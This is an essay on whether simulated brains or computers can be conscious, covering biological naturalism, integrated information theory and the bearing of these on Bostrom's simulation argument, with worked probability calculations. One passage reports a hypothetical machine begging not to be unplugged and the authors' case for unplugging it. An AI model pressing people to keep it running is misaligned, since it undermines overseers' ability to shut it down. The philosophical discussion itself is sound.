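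A simulated brain also differs from a living one in its timing. A computation in Turing's sense specifies the order of the steps but not how long they take, so a simulated air traffic controller running at a tenth of normal speed carries out the same computation as one running at full speed. In a living brain, fine differences in timing may matter. If consciousness depends on physical timing, the slow simulation might not feel the alarm that computational functionalists would expect.

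Seth also argues from "mortal computation", an idea he credits to Geoffrey Hinton and others. Software can outlive any particular machine only because computers keep correcting small errors so that every 1 stays a 1. These corrections use energy, and brains use so little that they probably don't work this way. If brains compute at all, their computations may be inseparable from the tissue that carries them out, in which case a digital computer could only approximate them with different computations.

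These points most weaken the story of replacing neurons with chips, which assumes that a chip could do a neuron's job. They weaken the idea of a conscious simulation less, because programmers could include the nitric oxide, the oxygen compounds and the relative timing of every signal, though such a program would be extremely demanding and perhaps inexact. Seth would have to object that simulated chemistry keeps nothing alive, so he needs a reason to think that being alive matters.

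Seth looks for that reason in predictive processing, a group of theories about perception. They hold that the brain guesses what is causing its sensory signals, compares the signals with what the guess predicts, and adjusts the guess to reduce the errors. Seth thinks that people consciously experience the content of these guesses. The brain also makes predictions about the inside of the body, mainly to control it. When someone stands up, for instance, their blood pressure has to rise briefly or they may faint.

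Seth uses this difference to explain why experiences feel the way they do. We see objects in space because visual predictions are about the world around us. Emotions feel good or bad because predictions about the body help keep it within the limits it needs to survive. He then extends the idea to single cells, which constantly rebuild their own parts and maintain their own boundaries, a process biologists call "autopoiesis". Computers don't produce themselves in this way, and neither do car factories, which only produce cars.

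Seth's account of emotions is the most persuasive part of his argument, but it concerns the brain's control of the body as a whole. A dialysis machine takes over some of that control from a patient's kidneys, and nobody supposes that the patient feels less. Seth could answer that the patient's cells still keep themselves alive. But his evidence about cells shows only that signalling and self-maintenance are hard to separate in neurons, not which of them produces feeling. A functionalist could accept everything he writes about emotions and conclude that a conscious machine must regulate something but need not be alive.

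Seth draws only a limited conclusion from the comparison with rainstorms. He writes that simulating something is sure to produce it only if computation is enough to produce it. Computation is not enough for rain or digestion, which by definition involve things like water and food. It would be enough for consciousness only if computational functionalism were true.

All this is correct, but it shows only that a simulated brain is not *guaranteed* to be conscious. Reichert thinks the topic of simulation distracts from the real issue. Functionalists care whether the brain and the computer carry out the same computation or perform the same function, and that could be true even if nobody ever used one as a model of the other. One program can model either a weight on a spring or a swinging pendulum, and functionalists don't care which of the two it models.

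Reichert also points out that biological naturalists face questions like the ones they ask functionalists. If it is unclear what counts as computing, it is also unclear what counts as being alive and which aspects of life matter to consciousness.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position: Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, give a much more confident answer. They imagine a machine that begs people not to switch it off when the only plug is needed for a premature baby. They would unplug the machine because they put the probability that it is conscious at about zero. In their view, "biological idealism", experience is fundamental and matter is how it appears from outside. A separate subject of experience exists only where something continually produces its own boundary, as living things do. They argue that a computer is not a subject because people decide where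 it ends and the power grid begins.

They add that a perfect simulation of a kidney doesn't filter blood, but this comparison has the same gap as Searle's. They acknowledge that their conclusion comes from biological idealism. Readers who reject that view can agree that organisms make their own boundaries and still ask why feeling should require such a boundary.

### What exists for itself

Integrated information theory (IIT), developed mainly by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, offers a more exact account of what computers lack. Most theories of consciousness start with the brain, but IIT starts with what its supporters take to be the essential features of experience and works out what a physical system must be like to have them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains that the system's parts must have causal power over one another,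 which requires feedback loops.

In a simplified example, two units, A and B, can each be on or off, and at every step each copies the other. If A is on and B is off, then at the next step A must be off and B on. Cutting the link from B to A and letting a coin toss decide A's state lowers the chance of correctly predicting the pair's next state from 1 to ½. Cutting the link from A to B instead has the same effect, so any cut makes the pair harder to predict.

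Suppose instead that B copies A, but A takes its state from something outside the pair. B does not influence A, so a cut in that direction changes nothing. According to IIT, the first pair has causal power over itself as a whole, and the second does not. Φ (phi), the theory's measure of integrated information, is roughly how much the least damaging cut would destroy. If some cut would destroy nothing, Φ is zero and the system as a whole has no experience.

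Φ depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, so systems that do the same job can have different values of Φ. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues describe three small networks that could count coins for a tollbooth that opens its gate after eight. All three give the same outputs and pass through the same overall sequence of states, but their internal connections differ, and so do the structures that IIT identifies with experience.

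Findlay, Marshall and colleagues applied IIT to computers in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024). They compared pairs of systems built from simple on-off units. One system in each pair was a basic stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory and carries them out in order. It simulated the other system's function perfectly. According to IIT, the two systems still did not have the same experience, whatever the simulated system did. The researchers concluded that a computer could reproduce human behaviour, possibly even by simulating every neuron, without reproducing human experience.

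When a computer simulates units A and B, the processor fetches one stored value, works out the next and writes it back, using the same circuits it uses for everything else. The stored values don't act on each other directly. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* reports that Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch (not the Koch who wrote about virtual cars) expect digital computers to have very low Φ, because each transistor depends on only a few others. Changing the program doesn't change this. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) adds that a computer would probably count as many small things rather than one.

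IIT does not require a conscious system to be biological. According to the same paper, a silicon brain would be conscious if its parts affected one another much as neurons do. But IIT is incompatible with computational functionalism, so a program that simulated that brain would not be conscious just because it ran the same computations.

Tononi and Koch connect this with the word "real". Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, write that "the brain is real, but a simulation of a brain is virtual." They compare consciousness to mass, since a computer that simulates a giant star doesn't bend space-time around itself. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

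1. To exist for itself, a system must have causal power over itself as a whole.
2. To be conscious is to exist for itself in this way.
3. A simulated brain has no such power of its own, and the computer that runs it doesn't have the brain's.
4. So the simulation does not have the brain's consciousness.

If "real" means existing for itself, then a simulated mind is not a real mind and therefore has no experiences. Under this definition, we can't infer that a system is conscious from the fact that it simulates consciousness. Austin's question "A real what?" doesn't avoid this conclusion, because the definition already specifies which kind of reality is meant.

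But the definition works only because line 2 is a theory of consciousness. Tononi and Koch accept that the computer is as real as the brain in the ordinary sense of "real". In their view, it isn't conscious because of the way its parts are connected, and a computer with different connections might be conscious whatever program it ran. Something that only counted coins could then have more experience than a program that discussed philosophy. Supporters of IIT accept that what a system does doesn't make it conscious, but functionalists will see this as a reason to reject the theory. They can accept all the calculations by Findlay and colleagues and still deny that Φ measures experience.

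## What the dispute does to the argument that we live in a simulation

The dispute over simulated brains matters to Bostrom's simulation argument, which works only if simulated people have experiences.

### Bostrom's three possibilities

Bostrom (2003), in *The Simulation Argument*, a short version written for the Times Higher Education Supplement, concludes that at least one of three claims is true:

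1. Almost no species at our level of development survives long enough to become technologically mature.
2. Almost no technologically mature civilisation is interested in simulating minds like ours.
3. We are almost certainly in a simulation.

He reasons that a mature civilisation could run an astronomical number of humanlike minds on a tiny fraction of its computers. Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations that reach this stage and run such simulations, and let *N* be the average number of simulated histories that each of them runs. If a simulated history contains as many people as a real one, the simulated share of all these people is:

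*fN* / (*fN* + 1)

Suppose only one of 100 civilisations runs simulations, so that *f* = 0.01. If it runs 100,000 simulated histories alongside the 100 unsimulated ones, the simulated share is 100,000/100,100, or about 99.9%.

Because *N* could be enormous, the share will be close to 1 unless *f* is tiny. In this example, *f* would have to fall to 1 in 100,000 to bring the share down to a half. *f* could be that small because civilisations die out (claim 1) or because they aren't interested (claim 2). Otherwise, nearly everyone with experiences like ours is simulated. Bostrom then applies a principle of indifference: if 1000 out of every 1001 people with experiences like yours are simulated, and you have no evidence about which kind you are, you should be 99.9% confident that you are simulated.

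In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) assigns a "substantial probability" to the claim that we are simulated but declines to give a number, partly because a number could suggest false precision. He doesn't think there is very strong evidence for or against any of the argument's three claims, so he gives each of them some weight.

Substrate independence enters the argument through *N*. Estimates of computing power can indicate how many brains a civilisation could simulate, but counting each one as a person with experiences requires a further assumption. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers calls Bostrom's division between assumptions and conclusions fairly arbitrary. Bostrom's list of possibilities includes extinction and lack of interest, but not the possibility that simulated people cannot be conscious, which would also prevent a simulated majority. Chalmers adds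 it, so someone who thinks that simulated brains feel nothing can choose that possibility and accept the rest of the reasoning.

### Counting only people with experiences

Let *c* be the fraction of simulated people who are conscious. The simulated share of all *conscious* people is then:

*cfN* / (*cfN* + 1)

With *f* = 0.01 and *N* = 100,000 as before, the results are:

| Fraction of simulated people who are conscious (*c*) | Simulated share of conscious people |
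|---|---|
| 1 | 1000/1001, about 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 100/101, about 99% |
| 0.001 | 1/2 |
| 0.00001 | about 1% |
| 0 | 0 |

Only conscious people should be counted, because the principle of indifference covers only the people you might be. You know that you have experiences, so you can't be a simulated person who has none, and a million such people would not make it more likely that you are simulated. Chalmers builds this condition into his version of the argument by counting only "humanlike" beings, which he defines as having roughly the same sorts of conscious experiences as we do.

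Bostrom also suggests in the FAQ that simulators might run a few important individuals in full detail and simulate the rest more crudely, without consciousness. So *c* could be well below 1 even if computational functionalism is true. But the table shows that the result hardly changes if nine-tenths of the simulated people are not conscious. When *N* is this large, the argument is seriously weakened only if conscious simulated people are extremely rare or impossible.

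Chalmers's rule is that your confidence in being simulated should equal the share of conscious people you expect to be simulated, averaged over the possibilities. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that all simulated people are conscious and a 90% chance that none are. The expected share is then 10% of 99.9% plus 90% of zero, or about 10%. Doubts about whether simulated people are conscious therefore reduce the probability roughly in proportion, however many simulations there are. It would be a mistake to put your *confidence* that they are conscious into the formula as *c*. Setting *c* to 0.1 would give 99%, which is the answer for a world in which a tenth of simulated people are known to be conscious.

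The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has such doubts, among others. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023), he asks why anyone would bother to simulate whole lives like ours, and suspects that experience depends on physical details of brains, such as large-scale electrical rhythms. Chalmers replied in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* (2024) that scientists would have good reasons to run such simulations. He added that even a doubter should give at least a 10% chance to conscious simulated people being possible and at least 10% to civilisations creating many of them. If the two are independent, the chance that most humanlike beings are simulated is at least 1%, which he considers enough to take the idea seriously.

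Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios*, accepts the first 10% but not the second. Simulators would have to create many billions of people in enough detail to include their hot showers and skateboard crashes, and he puts the chance of that far below 1%. Chalmers puts the chance that we are in a simulation at roughly 25% or more. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what future civilisations will do, which a theory of consciousness would not settle.

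### Is the premise widely accepted?

In the Times Higher Education Supplement, Bostrom described substrate independence as a common view. A reader, Richard Wilson, wrote in to dispute this. He quoted Bostrom as claiming that the theory was "widely accepted among cognitive scientists and philosophers of mind", and replied that many cognitive scientists are sceptical and that some philosophers don't even believe that the mind is the brain. In the version on his website, Bostrom more cautiously describes the theory as "quite widely (although not universally) accepted".

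Wilson's more important complaint is that Bostrom confused substrate independence with computational functionalism. A mind might not need neurons and still not be software. This is a fair criticism of the article, which says that a brain produces experience because it implements a certain computational architecture. Bostrom needs that stronger claim because his simulated people are programs. Wilson also points out that a simulation of Superman doesn't fly. Like Searle's rainstorm, this example doesn't show that a simulation can't think, because flying requires a physical effect that thinking may not.

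### Does simulating a brain make a computer like a brain?

Even someone who accepts substrate independence can reject Bostrom's argument. Beisbart (2014), in *Are We Sims?*, divides the premise into two claims:

1. Matter with a suitable structure has humanlike experiences.
2. A computer that simulates a brain very realistically has that structure.

Beisbart grants the first claim for the sake of argument and denies the second. He still accepts that the computer resembles the brain in some ways. Each state of the computer corresponds to a state of the model, which corresponds to a range of possible states of the brain, and the states follow one another in the same order. Without this match, nobody could use the computer to make predictions about the brain.

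But the match is between whole states, and Beisbart argues that the parts work differently. In a real galaxy, a star moves as it does because all the other stars pull on it. In a computer simulating the galaxy, the number for the star's position changes because the processor adds another number to it, following an instruction that has no counterpart in the galaxy. The computer may also store the same quantity in different places at different times. A computer simulating a brain would have these features too, so Beisbart concludes that its hardware doesn't share the brain's structure.

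He then presents a dilemma. If the computer is conscious only in the states that correspond to conscious states of the brain, its experience depends on a highly artificial property, because an engineer examining the circuits would find no simple physical feature that these states have in common. Beisbart compares this property to "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is grue, but nobody concludes that emeralds dug up after that date will be blue.

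If instead only natural physical properties of the circuits matter, a computer simulating a brain is not relevantly different from one simulating a galaxy. Either both are conscious or neither is, regardless of what they simulate.

The comparison with grue is too harsh. A computer may scatter a document across its memory and move the pieces from day to day. "Contains a spelling mistake" then corresponds to no simple physical feature of the memory chips, but it reliably predicts a mistake on the printed page. Because the computer keeps track of the pieces, changing a stored letter changes the printout. Properties like this can therefore have real effects, whereas grue is useless for prediction. Kanai and Ma's test allows for such cases because it is based on what happens when someone intervenes on a state.

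Beisbart could reply that experience may require a closer physical likeness than printing does. That is possible, and integrated information theory gives one account of why. But a functionalist who thinks stored values can count as parts of the system has no reason to accept his conclusion.

The argument is also limited to all-purpose computers. Beisbart allows that engineers might build special hardware with processors connected like neurons, and that such a machine could be enough like a brain to be conscious. He expects simulators to prefer ordinary computers because these are easier to use and would be needed to simulate the surroundings anyway. These reasons are practical, and a civilisation that wanted its simulated people to have experiences might well build the special hardware. If that hardware were much more expensive, *N* would be smaller, but *c* would not have to be zero.

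### Simulated people and brains in vats

Harnad (2022) objects to the very idea that we could be part of a simulation. His paper, *12 Points on Confusing Virtual Reality with Reality*, responds to a journal article on the probability that we live in one. In his view, a simulation is only symbols that people can interpret as a model of something, but virtual reality also needs a person with senses. For example, a program can send its output to goggles and gloves so that a real person wearing them seems to see and feel a melting ice cube, even though there is no ice cube.

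In an earlier post about Chalmers, Harnad imagines simulating the goggles, the gloves and the wearer as well. He says the result would be only more symbols, and no longer virtual reality. The 12 Points calls the idea that one might oneself be such a set of symbols "incoherent, circular, self-referential nonsense". People can interpret the symbols as a person, but Harnad thinks only a real mind can make that interpretation.

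Harnad is right to separate the two cases, but the idea that we are simulated is coherent. It would be circular if a simulated person existed only in somebody's interpretation. But functionalists think the simulated person has experiences because of how the computer's states affect one another, whether or not anybody interprets them. That view may be false, but it doesn't contradict itself. If Harnad is right about consciousness, the argument fails because *c* is zero.

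Chalmers similarly distinguishes *biosims* from *pure sims*. A biosim is a biological being connected to a simulation, like Neo in *The Matrix* or a brain in a vat. A pure sim is entirely simulated, including its brain. Because a biosim's mind is not simulated, even a strict biological naturalist can agree that it has experiences. Doubts about simulated consciousness therefore don't rule out every way of living in a simulation.

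Doubts about whether software can be conscious remove most of the statistical support for the idea that we live in a simulation. Godfrey-Smith points out that biosims, who are biological people connected to a simulation, are expensive because someone has to feed them. For the same reason, he notes, it makes no sense for the machines in *The Matrix* to use people as a source of electricity. Pure sims, who are entirely software, need only computers and power. Chalmers agrees that the statistical argument mainly supports pure sims, since they are probably easier to create in bulk.

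If no software is conscious, and one civilisation in a hundred keeps as many brains in vats as there were people in its history, then *f* = 0.01, *N* = 1, and only about 1% of people live in simulations. Bostrom says in the FAQ that if the proportion of brains in vats were small enough, we would have no serious reason to think that we are among them. He thinks his argument differs from traditional scepticism because it relies on evidence that simulated people could be extremely numerous.

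Summers and Arvan (2021), in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They cite evidence that brains are partly analogue, because the size of a neuron's electrical pulse can matter as well as whether it occurs, and neurons can influence one another through electric fields. They also discuss panpsychism, the view that experience or something like it is a basic feature of matter, as mass and charge are. If experience depends on continuous physical quantities, a digital computer would only represent them, just as a simulated mercury thermometer contains no expanding mercury. An analogue machine might do better, but if it reproduced enough of a brain's physics, it might be a brain.

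Summers and Arvan don't claim to know that any of this is true, but they argue that if it is, people may only be able to live in a simulation as brains in vats, and few civilisations would create many such brains with lives like ours. They suggest that people who enter virtual worlds usually want to be wizards or action heroes, and that a civilisation that had survived so long would probably not enslave people in vats. These guesses about motives are less persuasive than the point about resources, because nobody knows what such a civilisation would want.

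### Is being conscious evidence that we are not simulated?

Someone who thinks that simulated brains feel nothing can argue as follows:

1. No wholly simulated person is conscious.
2. I am conscious.
3. So I am not a wholly simulated person.

The argument is valid, though it leaves open that I am a brain in a vat. Chalmers accepts the inference. *Zombies in the Basement?* (Barta, 2024) quotes him as writing that if simulations can't be conscious, "our consciousness rules out the pure simulation hypothesis from the start." But he rejects line 1 because he thinks a simulated brain would have the same kind of experiences as the original. He would therefore expect to be conscious whether or not he was simulated, so on his view being conscious is no evidence either way.

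On other views, how strongly your being conscious counts as evidence depends on the factor *c*. In the worked example, 1000 of every 1001 people are simulated if we count everyone, conscious or not. If *c* is 0.001, only one of those thousand has experiences, so learning that you are conscious reduces the probability that you are simulated from 99.9% to 50%. If *c* is 1, the probability stays at 99.9%, and if *c* is 0, it falls to zero. Counting only conscious people already takes this evidence into account, so using it again would count it twice.

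An unconscious simulated person would recite the same three lines, but line 2 would be false. The argument therefore can't help an outsider find out whether a simulated person is conscious.

Barta agrees with Chalmers that consciousness is no evidence either way, but tries to show this without assuming substrate independence. The paper considers four views:

- **Only unsimulated beings can be conscious.** Being conscious would show that we are not simulated.
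- **Only simulated beings can be conscious.** Being conscious would show that we *are* simulated. We would be silicon-based simulations who mistakenly believed that we had carbon-based brains.
- **Both can be conscious.** Being conscious would show nothing. This is Chalmers's view.
- **Consciousness arises only from the relation between a simulation and the world that runs it.** Different versions of this view have different implications, which Barta thinks cancel out.

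Barta argues that we have access only to the experiences of whatever we are made of, so we can't say which other materials lack experiences. The paper therefore treats the first two views as equally plausible, and their opposite implications cancel out.

But those two views are not equally plausible. Sceptics have given reasons to think that living brains have something computers lack, such as metabolism or a certain physical structure. These reasons may not be good enough, but Barta gives no comparable reason to think that computers have something brains lack. The paper replies that we can't assume we are carbon-based when the question is whether we are simulated. Bostrom, however, starts from our ordinary picture of the world and tries to show that it has a surprising consequence. In that picture, biological brains are conscious, which the second view denies.

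Without the cancellation, anyone who gives some weight to the first view should treat their own consciousness as some evidence against being wholly simulated. Chalmers can say it is no evidence only because he accepts substrate independence.

### What "real" adds

Chalmers (2022) holds in *Reality+* that if we are in a simulation, our tables and oceans are real objects made of bits. If he is right, discovering that we are simulated would be much less alarming.

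The dispute doesn't affect the calculation. A virtual realist and someone who thinks simulated oceans are fictional can agree on *f*, *N* and *c*, and they will then calculate the same share. Bostrom doesn't think that saying a simulated world isn't "really real" makes anything clearer. He points out that it would be one part of reality, along with the computer that ran it and the civilisation that built the computer.

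Realism does help Chalmers with a different objection. Godfrey-Smith argues that if we seriously suspect that we are in a simulation, we should also suspect that our memories and background knowledge are fabricated. We would then have no reason to trust what we think we know about computers, which is where the simulation argument starts. Chalmers answers that most of our beliefs, including most of our science, would still be true in an ordinary simulation. Godfrey-Smith asks why we should trust memories that hidden agents with unknown motives can control. This is a good question, because a table could be real even if its owner's memory of buying it was false.

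Bostrom has a reply that doesn't depend on whether the table is real. If we are in a simulation, his third claim is true. If we aren't, our evidence about computing power is reliable, and the original argument shows that at least one of the three claims is true. But in the second case he still has to assume that simulated people would be conscious, and they might not be, even if their tables and oceans were real.
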